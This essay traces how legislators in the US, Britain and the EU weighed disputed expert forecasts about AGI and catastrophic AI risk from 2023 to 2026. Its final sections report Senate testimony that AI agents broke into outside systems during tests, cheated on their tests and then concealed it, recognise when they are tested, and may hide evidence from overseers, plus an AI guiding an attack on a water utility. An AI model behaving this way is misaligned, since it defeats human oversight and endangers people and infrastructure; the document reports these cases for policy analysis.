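The White House published the *2025 AI Action Plan* in July. The plan did not adopt a date for AGI or rule on whether the forecasts were speculative. It called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and proposed steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules. Anthropic welcomed the plan's support for data centres, federal use of AI and safety testing, and wrote that many of its recommendations reflected the company's comment. The company still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. Anthropic had an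 interest in appearing influential, and other commenters had asked for some of the same things, so its statement is weak evidence that its comment changed the plan. The administration could accept most of these proposals without believing Anthropic's dates, because faster permits and better testing would be useful even if powerful AI took another 20 years.

### Counting the citations in 2,664 comments

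*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counts the sources that commenters cited in 40 federal dockets on AI, at ten agencies. A docket is an agency's public file on a proposed rule or a request for information. The researchers started with 13,698 comments and excluded 10,452 that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals. After removing form letters and some attachments, they had 2,664. They used AI models to extract the citations and sort them by type. In a hand-checked sample, the models found 81% to 90% of the citation sentences, links and references.

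Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues used a statistical model that holds length constant. The estimates below are for a comment of typical length.

| Who commented | Expected citations | Compared with business |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 | 2.40 times |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 2.32 times |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 2.15 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.67 times |
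| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 |
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.62 times |

Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Over half of the 26,540 sources in the whole collection were websites, a category that ranges from technical reports to blog posts.

Tran and colleagues tested for information capture, in which an industry gains control over a regulator by overwhelming it with technical material. If companies were doing this through comments, they should cite more technical literature than other commenters, but they cite less. The researchers therefore found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators. They add that industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. A company may also rely on its reputation or its own data instead of citations, so citing few sources does not mean it has little influence.

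They also think the low count conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, and suggest that those calls may be a way to delay regulation. The tension is real, but the study compares whole sectors and doesn't test whether the companies that ask for evidence are the ones that cite little. Trade associations, which often represent companies, cite more than the companies do, especially legal and government sources, so counting businesses alone understates how much industry cites.

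More than half of the 779 commenters in the self-citation analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55% of all such citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses. (Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. Their table has universities doing so in 40% of the research they cite, and businesses in 16%.)

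Counting citations does not measure their quality. Anthropic's reference to Amodei's essay would count as one website, the same as a link to a careful technical report. It might not count as a self-citation, because the method matches web addresses to organisations and the essay is on Amodei's personal site. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers" because they cite many kinds of source. The term is Pielke's, for experts who widen the choices open to policymakers. But the study does not record what each comment recommends, and a group can cite many kinds of source in support of one policy.

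The study also does not measure the comments' influence. Many of the dockets have not led to a rule, so there is often no outcome to compare with the comments. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's work on 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court.

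### What counts as good science, and for whom

Of the research citations whose publication status Tran and colleagues could establish, 41.9% were to preprints, which are papers posted without peer review. The share did not differ reliably between types of commenter after the researchers adjusted for comment length and repeat commenters. About 43% of the distinct preprints later passed peer review, and others may still do so. AI researchers routinely post preprints because journals are slow, so an agency that ignored preprints would rely on older evidence about a technology that changes within months.

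Recent presidents have told agencies to use good science without settling such questions. In January 2021 President Biden committed agencies to decisions "guided by the best available science and data". President Trump withdrew that memorandum in January 2025, and on 23 May he signed the order "Restoring Gold Standard Science". Its criteria for the science agencies must use include reproducibility, transparency and unbiased peer review. It also tells agencies not to rely on highly unlikely worst-case scenarios unless the law requires it or the scenario is relevant to the decision. An official could use that instruction to dismiss a 2% chance of catastrophe from AI, or could decide that 2% is not highly unlikely when the harm is so large.

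Even a shared standard would not give both parties the same evidence. Tran and colleagues report a 2025 study in *Science* by Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang, who examined the research cited by congressional committees and by think tanks aligned with each party. Only 5% of the papers were cited by both sides. The study did not look at public comments, and Tran and colleagues sorted commenters by type of organisation, not by party, so neither shows whether AI comments divide in the same way. If committees cite AI research as the study found, a Republican and a Democratic chair could both ask for evidence-based policy and cite sound research, yet have almost no papers in common.

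## Britain, the European Union and the international report, 2023 to 2026

Members of a British select committee must decide what to make of disagreement among their witnesses because they have to publish a report, whereas a US hearing can end without anyone having to say who was right. Two select committees reported on such disagreements in 2023 and 2024, when ministers were deciding whether Britain needed an AI law.

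### Two committees and existential risk

In *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed twelve challenges for policymakers and put existential risk last. The MPs wrote that "some people think that AI is a major threat to human life" and that, if this is possible, governance should protect national security. They described the disagreement without resolving it and told the government to address all twelve challenges.

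Two Oxford researchers had told the committee in person that the danger was real. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning, said that predictions of catastrophe could come true. His colleague Michael Cohen compared the race for advanced AI to a race for a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would kill everyone if pressed, and said nobody would race for it if everyone understood what it did. For the opposing view, the MPs' section on existential risk relied on the press. It quoted Joelle Pineau of Meta, who had told *MIT Technology Review* that a focus on AGI crowds out other discussions, and an editor at the magazine who thought that what sounds like bad science fiction may be just that.

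Osborne also said that existing systems were "very far from human-level intelligence", which is consistent with fearing later ones. He called predicting the future "a mug's game", but added that the technology had repeatedly far exceeded experts' expectations.

Elsewhere, the MPs did take a side, writing that nobody should view AI as creating "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". Sentience has little to do with the danger the witnesses described, and self-improvement was one of the points in dispute.

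The committee still asked for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next legislative programme. It argued mainly that other countries would otherwise set the rules, an argument that applied whether or not Osborne was right. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had told another committee in July that it was "too early" to know what safeguards would look like, and that the first steps probably didn't need legislation.

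The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was more willing to judge how likely the risks were. Its February 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*, examined the next three years. The peers thought it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise in that time, and highly likely that they would not within a decade. They considered a smaller catastrophe, with thousands of deaths in Britain, unlikely within three years but could not rule it out.

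A witness who feared losing control of AI in 2040 could have accepted the three-year forecast and still wanted preparations to begin. The ten-year forecast was bolder, given that experts in the field, as Osborne had said, kept being surprised.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee thought fears that AI threatens human existence were exaggerated and should not distract ministers from more immediate problems, according to Decision Marketing's *Govt’s AI apocalypse fears ‘put UK tech goldrush at risk’*. It also wanted compulsory safety tests for high-risk models. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) adds that the committee thought the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture.

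When the Lords debated the report that November, Lord Strasburger complained that it gave existential risk only seven of its 259 paragraphs. He argued that even a very unlikely catastrophe justified action, and quoted the astronomer Lord Rees, who had compared spending on such risks to fire insurance, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*. The number of paragraphs is a poor measure of how carefully the committee considered the risk. The insurance comparison is a better argument, although the risk of a house fire can be estimated from past fires, and there is no similar record for AI catastrophes.

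### Waiting for understanding to mature

On 6 February 2024, four days after the Lords report, Sunak's government responded to the public consultation on its AI white paper. Ministers accepted that every country would eventually need AI legislation, but only "once understanding of risk has matured". They warned that binding rules introduced too soon could fail to reduce the risks, go out of date or stifle innovation. They would consider a law if voluntary measures and existing powers proved inadequate and ministers had found a targeted remedy.

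The ministers used uncertainty more moderately than the tobacco companies, which had claimed that nobody had proved any harm. The ministers doubted that anyone knew which rules would reduce the danger, but they did not deny the danger itself. However, they set no date and did not explain how they would recognise mature understanding.

Their plan also depended on companies supplying the evidence. In November 2023 the government had set up an AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models. Parliament's joint human rights committee pointed out in 2026 that developers work with the institute voluntarily and that it has no statutory power. A company could therefore delay legislation by withholding evidence.

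In its final report in May 2024, the Commons science committee supported the existing approach, in which each regulator covers its own sector, but said the next government should be ready to legislate if regulators lacked the powers they needed, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. Labour won the election that July, having promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but did not introduce a bill. In October 2025 a witness told the human rights committee that the consultation on the bill had slipped again and that the government described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to a transcript from UK Parliament.

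A law limited to future models would have covered the danger experts disagreed about most, but not discrimination and other harms that were already occurring. The focus on future models also gave ministers an easy reason to wait, because those models did not exist yet. According to Westminster Brief, Lord Holmes, who wanted a general AI law, attacked the government's "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach" in a Lords debate in June 2026.

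### The call for a bill in September 2026

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses and prior approval for other high-risk uses.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard evidence from Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%. A member introduced him by quoting Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could supersede humans, and the committee then asked what this would mean for the human race. But it based its recommendations on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to obtain a remedy when AI harms them, and no heading in its report mentions AGI. Its examples included deepfake sexual images and the profiling of prisoners.

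This made a bill harder to postpone, because ministers could not answer the case for it by pointing to disagreement about the future. The chair, Alex Sobel, treated uncertainty as a reason to hurry. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights quotes him saying that AI's impact was hard to predict and that protections could not wait until the risks became reality.

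The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave different answers on AI regulation inside and outside Parliament. In a letter of 23 September to the chair of the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At an event during the Labour Party conference, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that Britain lacked the power supply and data centres to build one, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

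Breese (2026) asked lawyers about this in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. John Buyers of the firm CMS said Narayan was "overstating the position". Developers can train on material they own or license, and those who use other material usually risk a lawsuit rather than prosecution. A limit on training in Britain also doesn't protect people there from a system trained abroad. For example, when the image company Getty sued Stability AI in London, it had to drop its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain.

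Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers answered the human rights committee on 20 November, six days late, and emphasised the role of existing regulators. (An open letter that Open Rights Group published as *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) on 1 December still complained that no reply had appeared, so its signatories had probably written it earlier.)

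### Burnham's evidence of 30 November

Another committee applied pressure over loss of control. On 13 October the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety, then immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Officials and the AI Security Institute followed. Members could hear each side answer the other, which the House hearing of 2018 had barely allowed. But the committee's account of the day mentions no independent scientist who doubted the danger.

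Five weeks later, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that frontier models were "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". The MPs identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The state had no statutory right of access to models and no power to stop a dangerous one, and companies had no general duty to report incidents.

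Prime Minister Andy Burnham discussed the subject on 30 November, when he gave evidence to the Commons Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other committees. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, questioned him and posted the transcript as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). In it, Burnham quotes a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outrun people's capacity to oversee and control it. It was also highly uncertain whether AI could build better AI without any human involvement.

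Burnham presented this uncertainty as a reason to act. He proposed four principles: people must be able to control AI and intervene, developers must disclose risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check them, and AI should serve the public good. Britain would seek agreement on a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He told the committee that AI companies themselves had said intervention was needed.

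The uncertainty was less prominent in the government's publicity. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham said AI was advancing "towards systems that could build themselves without human control" and that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". The statement did not repeat the institute's words "highly uncertain". The letter and the transcript are better sources for what the government's experts thought.

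Asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. One argument for that order is that American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so a British law would have limited reach. Companies would also rather follow one set of rules than twenty. But agreement at the G20 depends on governments that have little wish to be bound. In September, hours before Burnham spoke to the United Nations, President Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* (Hits Radio). That month Britain had also not signed a Finnish-led declaration on keeping AI under human control, according to *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026).

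The G20 summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards before then. Ministers had postponed a law in 2024 because they did not understand the risks well enough. By the end of 2026 the law still had no timetable, although the risks alarmed the prime minister.

### Loss of control in the EU's AI Act

The European Union did legislate, and it borrowed some wording from Britain. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act mainly covered particular uses of AI, such as software for choosing job applicants, and included no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament wanted duties for the companies that make such models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, worried about European developers, argued for codes of conduct instead. The dispute was more about whether to regulate a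 technology or its uses than about whether AI might escape control. Negotiators agreed in December to keep binding duties.

Recital 110 of the Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law, lists risks to which "international approaches" have drawn attention. They include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. The phrase about control comes almost word for word from the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at Sunak's AI safety summit in November 2023. Legislators could therefore rely on a diplomatic text that many governments had already accepted, without deciding whether loss of control was likely.

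Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not impose duties. Article 55 is binding and requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act defines these partly by their "reasonably foreseeable" effects on health, safety, rights or society, so a developer can't dismiss a risk just because it has not happened yet. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. As in the American state laws, the duties do not depend on whether a model counts as AGI.

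The Act left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups on safety. The final code, published on 10 July 2025, requires signatories to examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which the code describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

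Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who thought the drafters had chosen the wrong dangers. The first draft, in November 2024, also listed large-scale discrimination. Later drafts moved it out of the compulsory list, and several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested. Discrimination by AI is much better documented than loss of control, so the drafters were not ranking risks by the strength of the evidence. They could argue that a loss of control would be severe, or that the Act's definition covers risks specific to the most capable models, while discrimination also occurs in much simpler systems.

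Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the loss-of-control provisions.

### The Commission president's forecast

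European officials have also relied on people who expect rapid progress. At a conference on the EU budget on 20 May 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, and "now we expect this to happen already next year". She was arguing that the next budget should be more flexible, because nobody could know where the technology would be by the end of it.

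When asked for the evidence under the EU's access-to-documents rules, the Commission cited public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. In November 2025 dozens of scientists wrote to von der Leyen asking her to withdraw the claim. They called the executives' statements marketing and objected that a public authority had repeated them as if they were scientific findings.

The scientists were right about the evidence. All three executives gain when governments expect rapid progress, and none of their statements was a study outsiders could check. Anthropic's filing to the White House in March 2025 had also been more careful, giving late 2026 only as the earliest date.

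The forecast looks better now than it did then. "Approach human reasoning" is too vague to test strictly, but AI's mathematical results in 2026 count in its favour. That doesn't make the Commission's method sound, because an official who relies on interested parties will sometimes be right. Her main conclusion, that the budget should be flexible, depended only on the pace of AI being uncertain, and she could have supported it with the wide spread of expert forecasts.

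Von der Leyen had also cited the pessimistic experts. In her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023, she quoted the statement by AI scientists and executives on the risk of extinction and called for a global panel on AI similar to the IPCC.

### The International AI Safety Report

The closest thing to such a panel began at the Bletchley summit, where governments agreed to support a regular scientific review of AI's risks. Bengio chairs the review, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second report. Its advisory panel has members nominated by more than 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

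The panel comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide the content. At the IPCC, governments must agree on every line of the summary. The AI experts can therefore work faster and write more freely, but a government can disregard their conclusions more easily because it never agreed to the wording. According to *TIME*, the United States declined to back the 2026 edition.

Bengio's group mainly describes disagreement in words. On loss of control, the 2025 edition reports broad agreement that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, but says that some experts consider the scenario implausible, some consider it likely, and some think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This is accurate and better than a false average, but it doesn't tell legislators how many experts hold each view. Unlike the IPCC, the report also doesn't attach defined probabilities to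 words such as "likely". A committee member could therefore cite the same page for any of the three positions.

The 2025 edition introduced the "evidence dilemma", which arises because AI's abilities can change quickly while good evidence about the risks accumulates slowly. If governments act early on weak evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance may leave them unprepared or make harm impossible to prevent. It describes two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments can decide in advance which warning signs will trigger which measures, as in if-then commitments, or they can require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

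The dilemma fairly describes the problem British ministers faced, and it raises a difficulty for their 2024 proposal to legislate once understanding had matured. If the technology keeps changing faster than scientists can study it, that moment may never come. Still, the dilemma doesn't show that acting early is better. That depends on how burdensome a rule would be and whether governments could reverse it, as the debate over proof in 2024 and 2025 brought out.

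The 2026 edition gives no date for AGI. It says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or speed up sharply. According to the report, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. If the trend continued, it says, systems could handle software tasks lasting several days by 2030. By December, the best public systems were often finishing day-long tasks, so progress so far is closest to the fastest of the three possibilities.

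An annual review of any fast-moving subject will miss developments that come after it is written. Bengio had to add a note to the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report about test results that OpenAI announced after the writers had finished. The group has since published shorter updates between editions.

Legislatures have used the report mostly indirectly. Newsom's expert panel cited it in the California Report, which informed the findings in SB 53. In Britain, the witness who told the human rights committee about the delayed consultation in October 2025 also said that ministers had no plan to deal comprehensively with the present-day risks set out in "their own International AI Safety Report". That is a reasonable criticism, since the government had paid for the report and then delayed legislation. When Burnham wanted scientific authority in November 2026, he instead quoted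 a four-page letter that his own institute had written the day before. A letter can be up to date, but it gives one institution's judgement without the record of who disagrees that the international report provides.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. Each year they must summarise existing research in a form that is useful for policy but does not recommend particular policies, and they may not cover military uses. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, voted against, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

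## Congress and the White House, 2025 to December 2026

In February 2025, a year before the administration voted against the UN panel, Vice President JD Vance told a summit of governments in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". But in May he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the work of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027*, companies automate their own research and, in one of two endings, lose control of the resulting AI. Douthat asked whether the government could call a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

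The argument that a rival would build AGI anyway does not depend on what experts think about AGI. Someone who believes that AGI is close and dangerous can still oppose slowing down because they accept it. By the autumn of 2026, senators who opposed a pause relied on this argument much more than on doubts about the experts.

### Members ask about AGI, June 2025

In 2018 and 2023, members of Congress mostly asked witnesses when AGI would arrive. On 25 June 2025, at a hearing of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, they asked what the government should do about it. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, said he was working on an "AGI Safety Act" that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, that lost control of its AI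 could create an independent actor that every government would have to deal with.

Krishnamoorthi's idea would need a legal definition of AGI, which the Senate's roadmap had left to the committees a year earlier. Tokuda's question was about control, not how closely a system matched human ability, so it didn't need one.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified to the committee that the company expected truly transformative technology by the end of 2026. That forecast was closer to Anthropic's public announcement in March than to its more cautious filing with the White House. The other two witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who ran an advocacy group on AI policy. None of the three was an AI researcher, so the panel was poorly placed to test Clark's date.

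### The attempts to block state laws

On 8 May 2025 Sam Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that AI companies would find it very hard to comply with 50 different sets of rules. He also said that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous". Two years earlier, he had proposed licensing to a Judiciary subcommittee. On 22 May the House passed, by 215 votes to 214, a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years.

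The ban's length made AGI timelines matter in practice, and two critics questioned that length outside formal proceedings. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, wrote on social media in June that she had not known about the ban and would have opposed it, because "we have no idea what AI will be capable of" in ten years. Dario Amodei argued in the *New York Times* that AI was moving too fast for a ten-year ban and could change the world fundamentally within two years.

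Greene's argument did not depend on a forecast, because she saw ignorance of the future as a reason to leave states free to act. Amodei's argument depended much more on his dates. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, so by that forecast the ban would probably have expired first. If Amodei was right, the ban would have been in force during the years that mattered most.

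On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed the amendment, argued that states had to be able to protect children and musicians until Congress did. Most of the public argument was about harms of that kind, so the vote is poor evidence of what senators thought about AGI. In the autumn Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but they gave up in early December.

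President Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. The Federal Register published it five days later as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

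### Did officials cite slower progress?

Between the Senate vote and the order, two White House advisers argued that AGI was further away than people had feared. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected a bigger advance. Days later David Sacks, the president's chief adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now "effectively proven wrong".

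Sacks pointed out that the leading models had similar scores and that no company was pulling away from the rest. This is evidence against the fear that one company will suddenly outrun the others, but it reveals little about the speed of progress, since several companies can advance quickly at once. Hobbhahn (2026) reports in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that when Anthropic's Claude was asked to speed up the code for training a small model, it made the code 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is a single task, and an unusually favourable one because AI companies work hardest on automating their own work, but the result is still difficult to reconcile with Krishnan's "proven wrong".

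In the order, Trump made three complaints about state laws: that 50 different regimes are hard to comply with, that some laws push companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate beyond the state's borders. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, had made the first complaint to a Senate Commerce subcommittee on 10 September. Trump also wrote that the country was in a race with its adversaries. He did not cite slower progress.

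A draft of the AI executive order that leaked in November came closer to the expert dispute than the final order did. It described SB 53, California's disclosure law, as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. The final order dropped that remark, as Broadband Breakfast's *Conceptual Redline of Draft AI Executive Order and Final Order* shows. The EPA made a similar change two months later, when it dropped its argument about uncertain climate science and kept its legal ones. In both cases the remaining arguments were easier to defend. The government can argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce without taking a position on AI risk, whereas calling catastrophe speculative invites people to ask for evidence.

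Officials did cite slower progress to argue against alarm, but they did so on social media, and only after the first attempt at preemption had failed. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that state rules would hold the country back in an AI race. If AGI is a long way off, a few years of state disclosure rules would make little difference in a race to build it, so the two claims are consistent only if the race is mainly for customers.

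### The warnings of September 2026

By mid-2026 Trump had accepted some federal oversight of AI. On 2 June he signed an order on it, less than two weeks after postponing a signing ceremony because of his concerns about a similar policy (O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). That summer AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests.

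Lawmakers reacted to those disclosures within days. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes two proposals made on 23 July. The AI Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt AI models. A bill from six House members of both parties would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for security audits by independent auditors that the Commerce Department accredits.

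In September, members began to cite warnings about extinction. Josh Hawley, who had led the Judiciary subcommittee's hearings with Richard Blumenthal in 2023, now chaired a Homeland Security subcommittee. He opened an investigation into what he called OpenAI's "reckless" handling of the tests with a letter to Altman. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he wrote that "more AI experts are warning about the existential risks of AI" and that three Anthropic researchers had that week put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) describes Hawley as using these warnings to bolster the inquiry.

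Hawley's official letter repeated an estimate that had been circulating in the press. The quoted passage doesn't show how unusual the estimate was. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a probability of no more than 10% even to a much smaller catastrophe over a much longer period. But Hawley was asking what OpenAI's staff had done after they noticed a problem, and he would have had grounds to ask that even if every expert had thought extinction impossible.

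The heads of the largest companies were also asking for restraint. Kokotajlo later told the Senate that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" (Kokotajlo, 2026). Members of Congress disagreed about how to respond. Gold and Wu (2026) reported on 14 September that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical and feared that the talks would leave the industry to police itself. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, told CNN that he wanted a "partnership" with the companies.

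Some of the advice to senators left no public record. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who all take the risk of catastrophe seriously, were to speak in a one-hour session. Like the Insight Forums of 2023, such a briefing can change members' minds without leaving a transcript to compare with their later statements.

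Trump answered the warnings mostly in speeches and remarks to reporters. At the United Nations on 22 September he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). He also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A week later he and Johnson met AI executives in private. The White House announced that the executives had signed a commitment to certain safety values, including "layers of controls and audits". Trump called the commitment "morally binding" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026), but it has no legal force.

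### The Senate hearing of 30 September

The day after that meeting, Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). The five witnesses were Chris Painter of METR, who had testified in California on SB 1047; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown; Kurt Gaudette of the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos; and Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research group. Hawley also invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday.

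In the most important forecast, Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that AI systems would do all of AI research, not only the coding, by the end of 2028. Press summaries could easily turn this into a forecast of AGI, which is broader. He called the figure a personal guess and said it was unclear when the companies would succeed.

He argued that AI systems already write almost all the code at the leading companies, and that the companies have started training them to do the rest of the research. If that works, he said, each company will have groups of AI agents hundreds of times larger than the one in the summer's best-known incident, which had about a thousand. People now manage AI workers, but he forecast that they would come to resemble the board of directors of a company whose employees are all AIs, and would depend on the AIs to explain what was going on. He added that existing systems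 sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them and hide it, and that if much more capable ones do the same, people may notice too late.

A sceptic could accept the first steps and reject the later ones. Automating research may not speed it up much if the number of chips limits experiments, and a company might keep enough human checks to catch a misbehaving system. Kokotajlo gave three reasons to doubt the checks: models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming harder to read, and they are getting good enough at hacking to hide the evidence. The first two are observations about existing models, while the third also relies on a guess about what a more capable system would choose to do.

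Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hobbhahn said companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. He gave no probability, so his forecast is compatible with Kokotajlo's and with a much lower one. The expert panel's estimate of roughly 40% for AGI by 2050 does not contradict either man's forecast, because the panel's definition covers nearly every non-physical job and a system could run a research laboratory without meeting it. But Kokotajlo described automated research as the companies' route to AI better than the best humans at everything, and he expects such AI much sooner than the median expert does.

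In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), Painter kept to past events, writing that policymakers needed reliable information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems". He testified that the agents in the summer's incident had worked out ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to conceal it. This is the most useful kind of evidence for a legislature, because lawmakers can act on it without accepting a forecast. Its weakness is that companies control access to it. Kokotajlo complained that METR was allowed to investigate only one of several incidents and had six days on the premises.

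Ohm said that existing law could already cover some cases, through state negligence and product liability claims and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices. He considered criminal law a worse fit because it often requires proof of intent, a test written for people. He urged Congress to consider strict liability when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure, so that developers would pay for the harm without anyone having to prove fault. He did not want to wait years for a complete AI statute.

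Gaudette came closest to playing down the danger. He said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial systems, but not necessarily inventing new ways to attack them. In his example, an AI system directed an attacker towards the controls of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. His claim about marginal risk led him to recommend ordinary defences, such as better information-sharing and a clear federal contact for utilities under attack.

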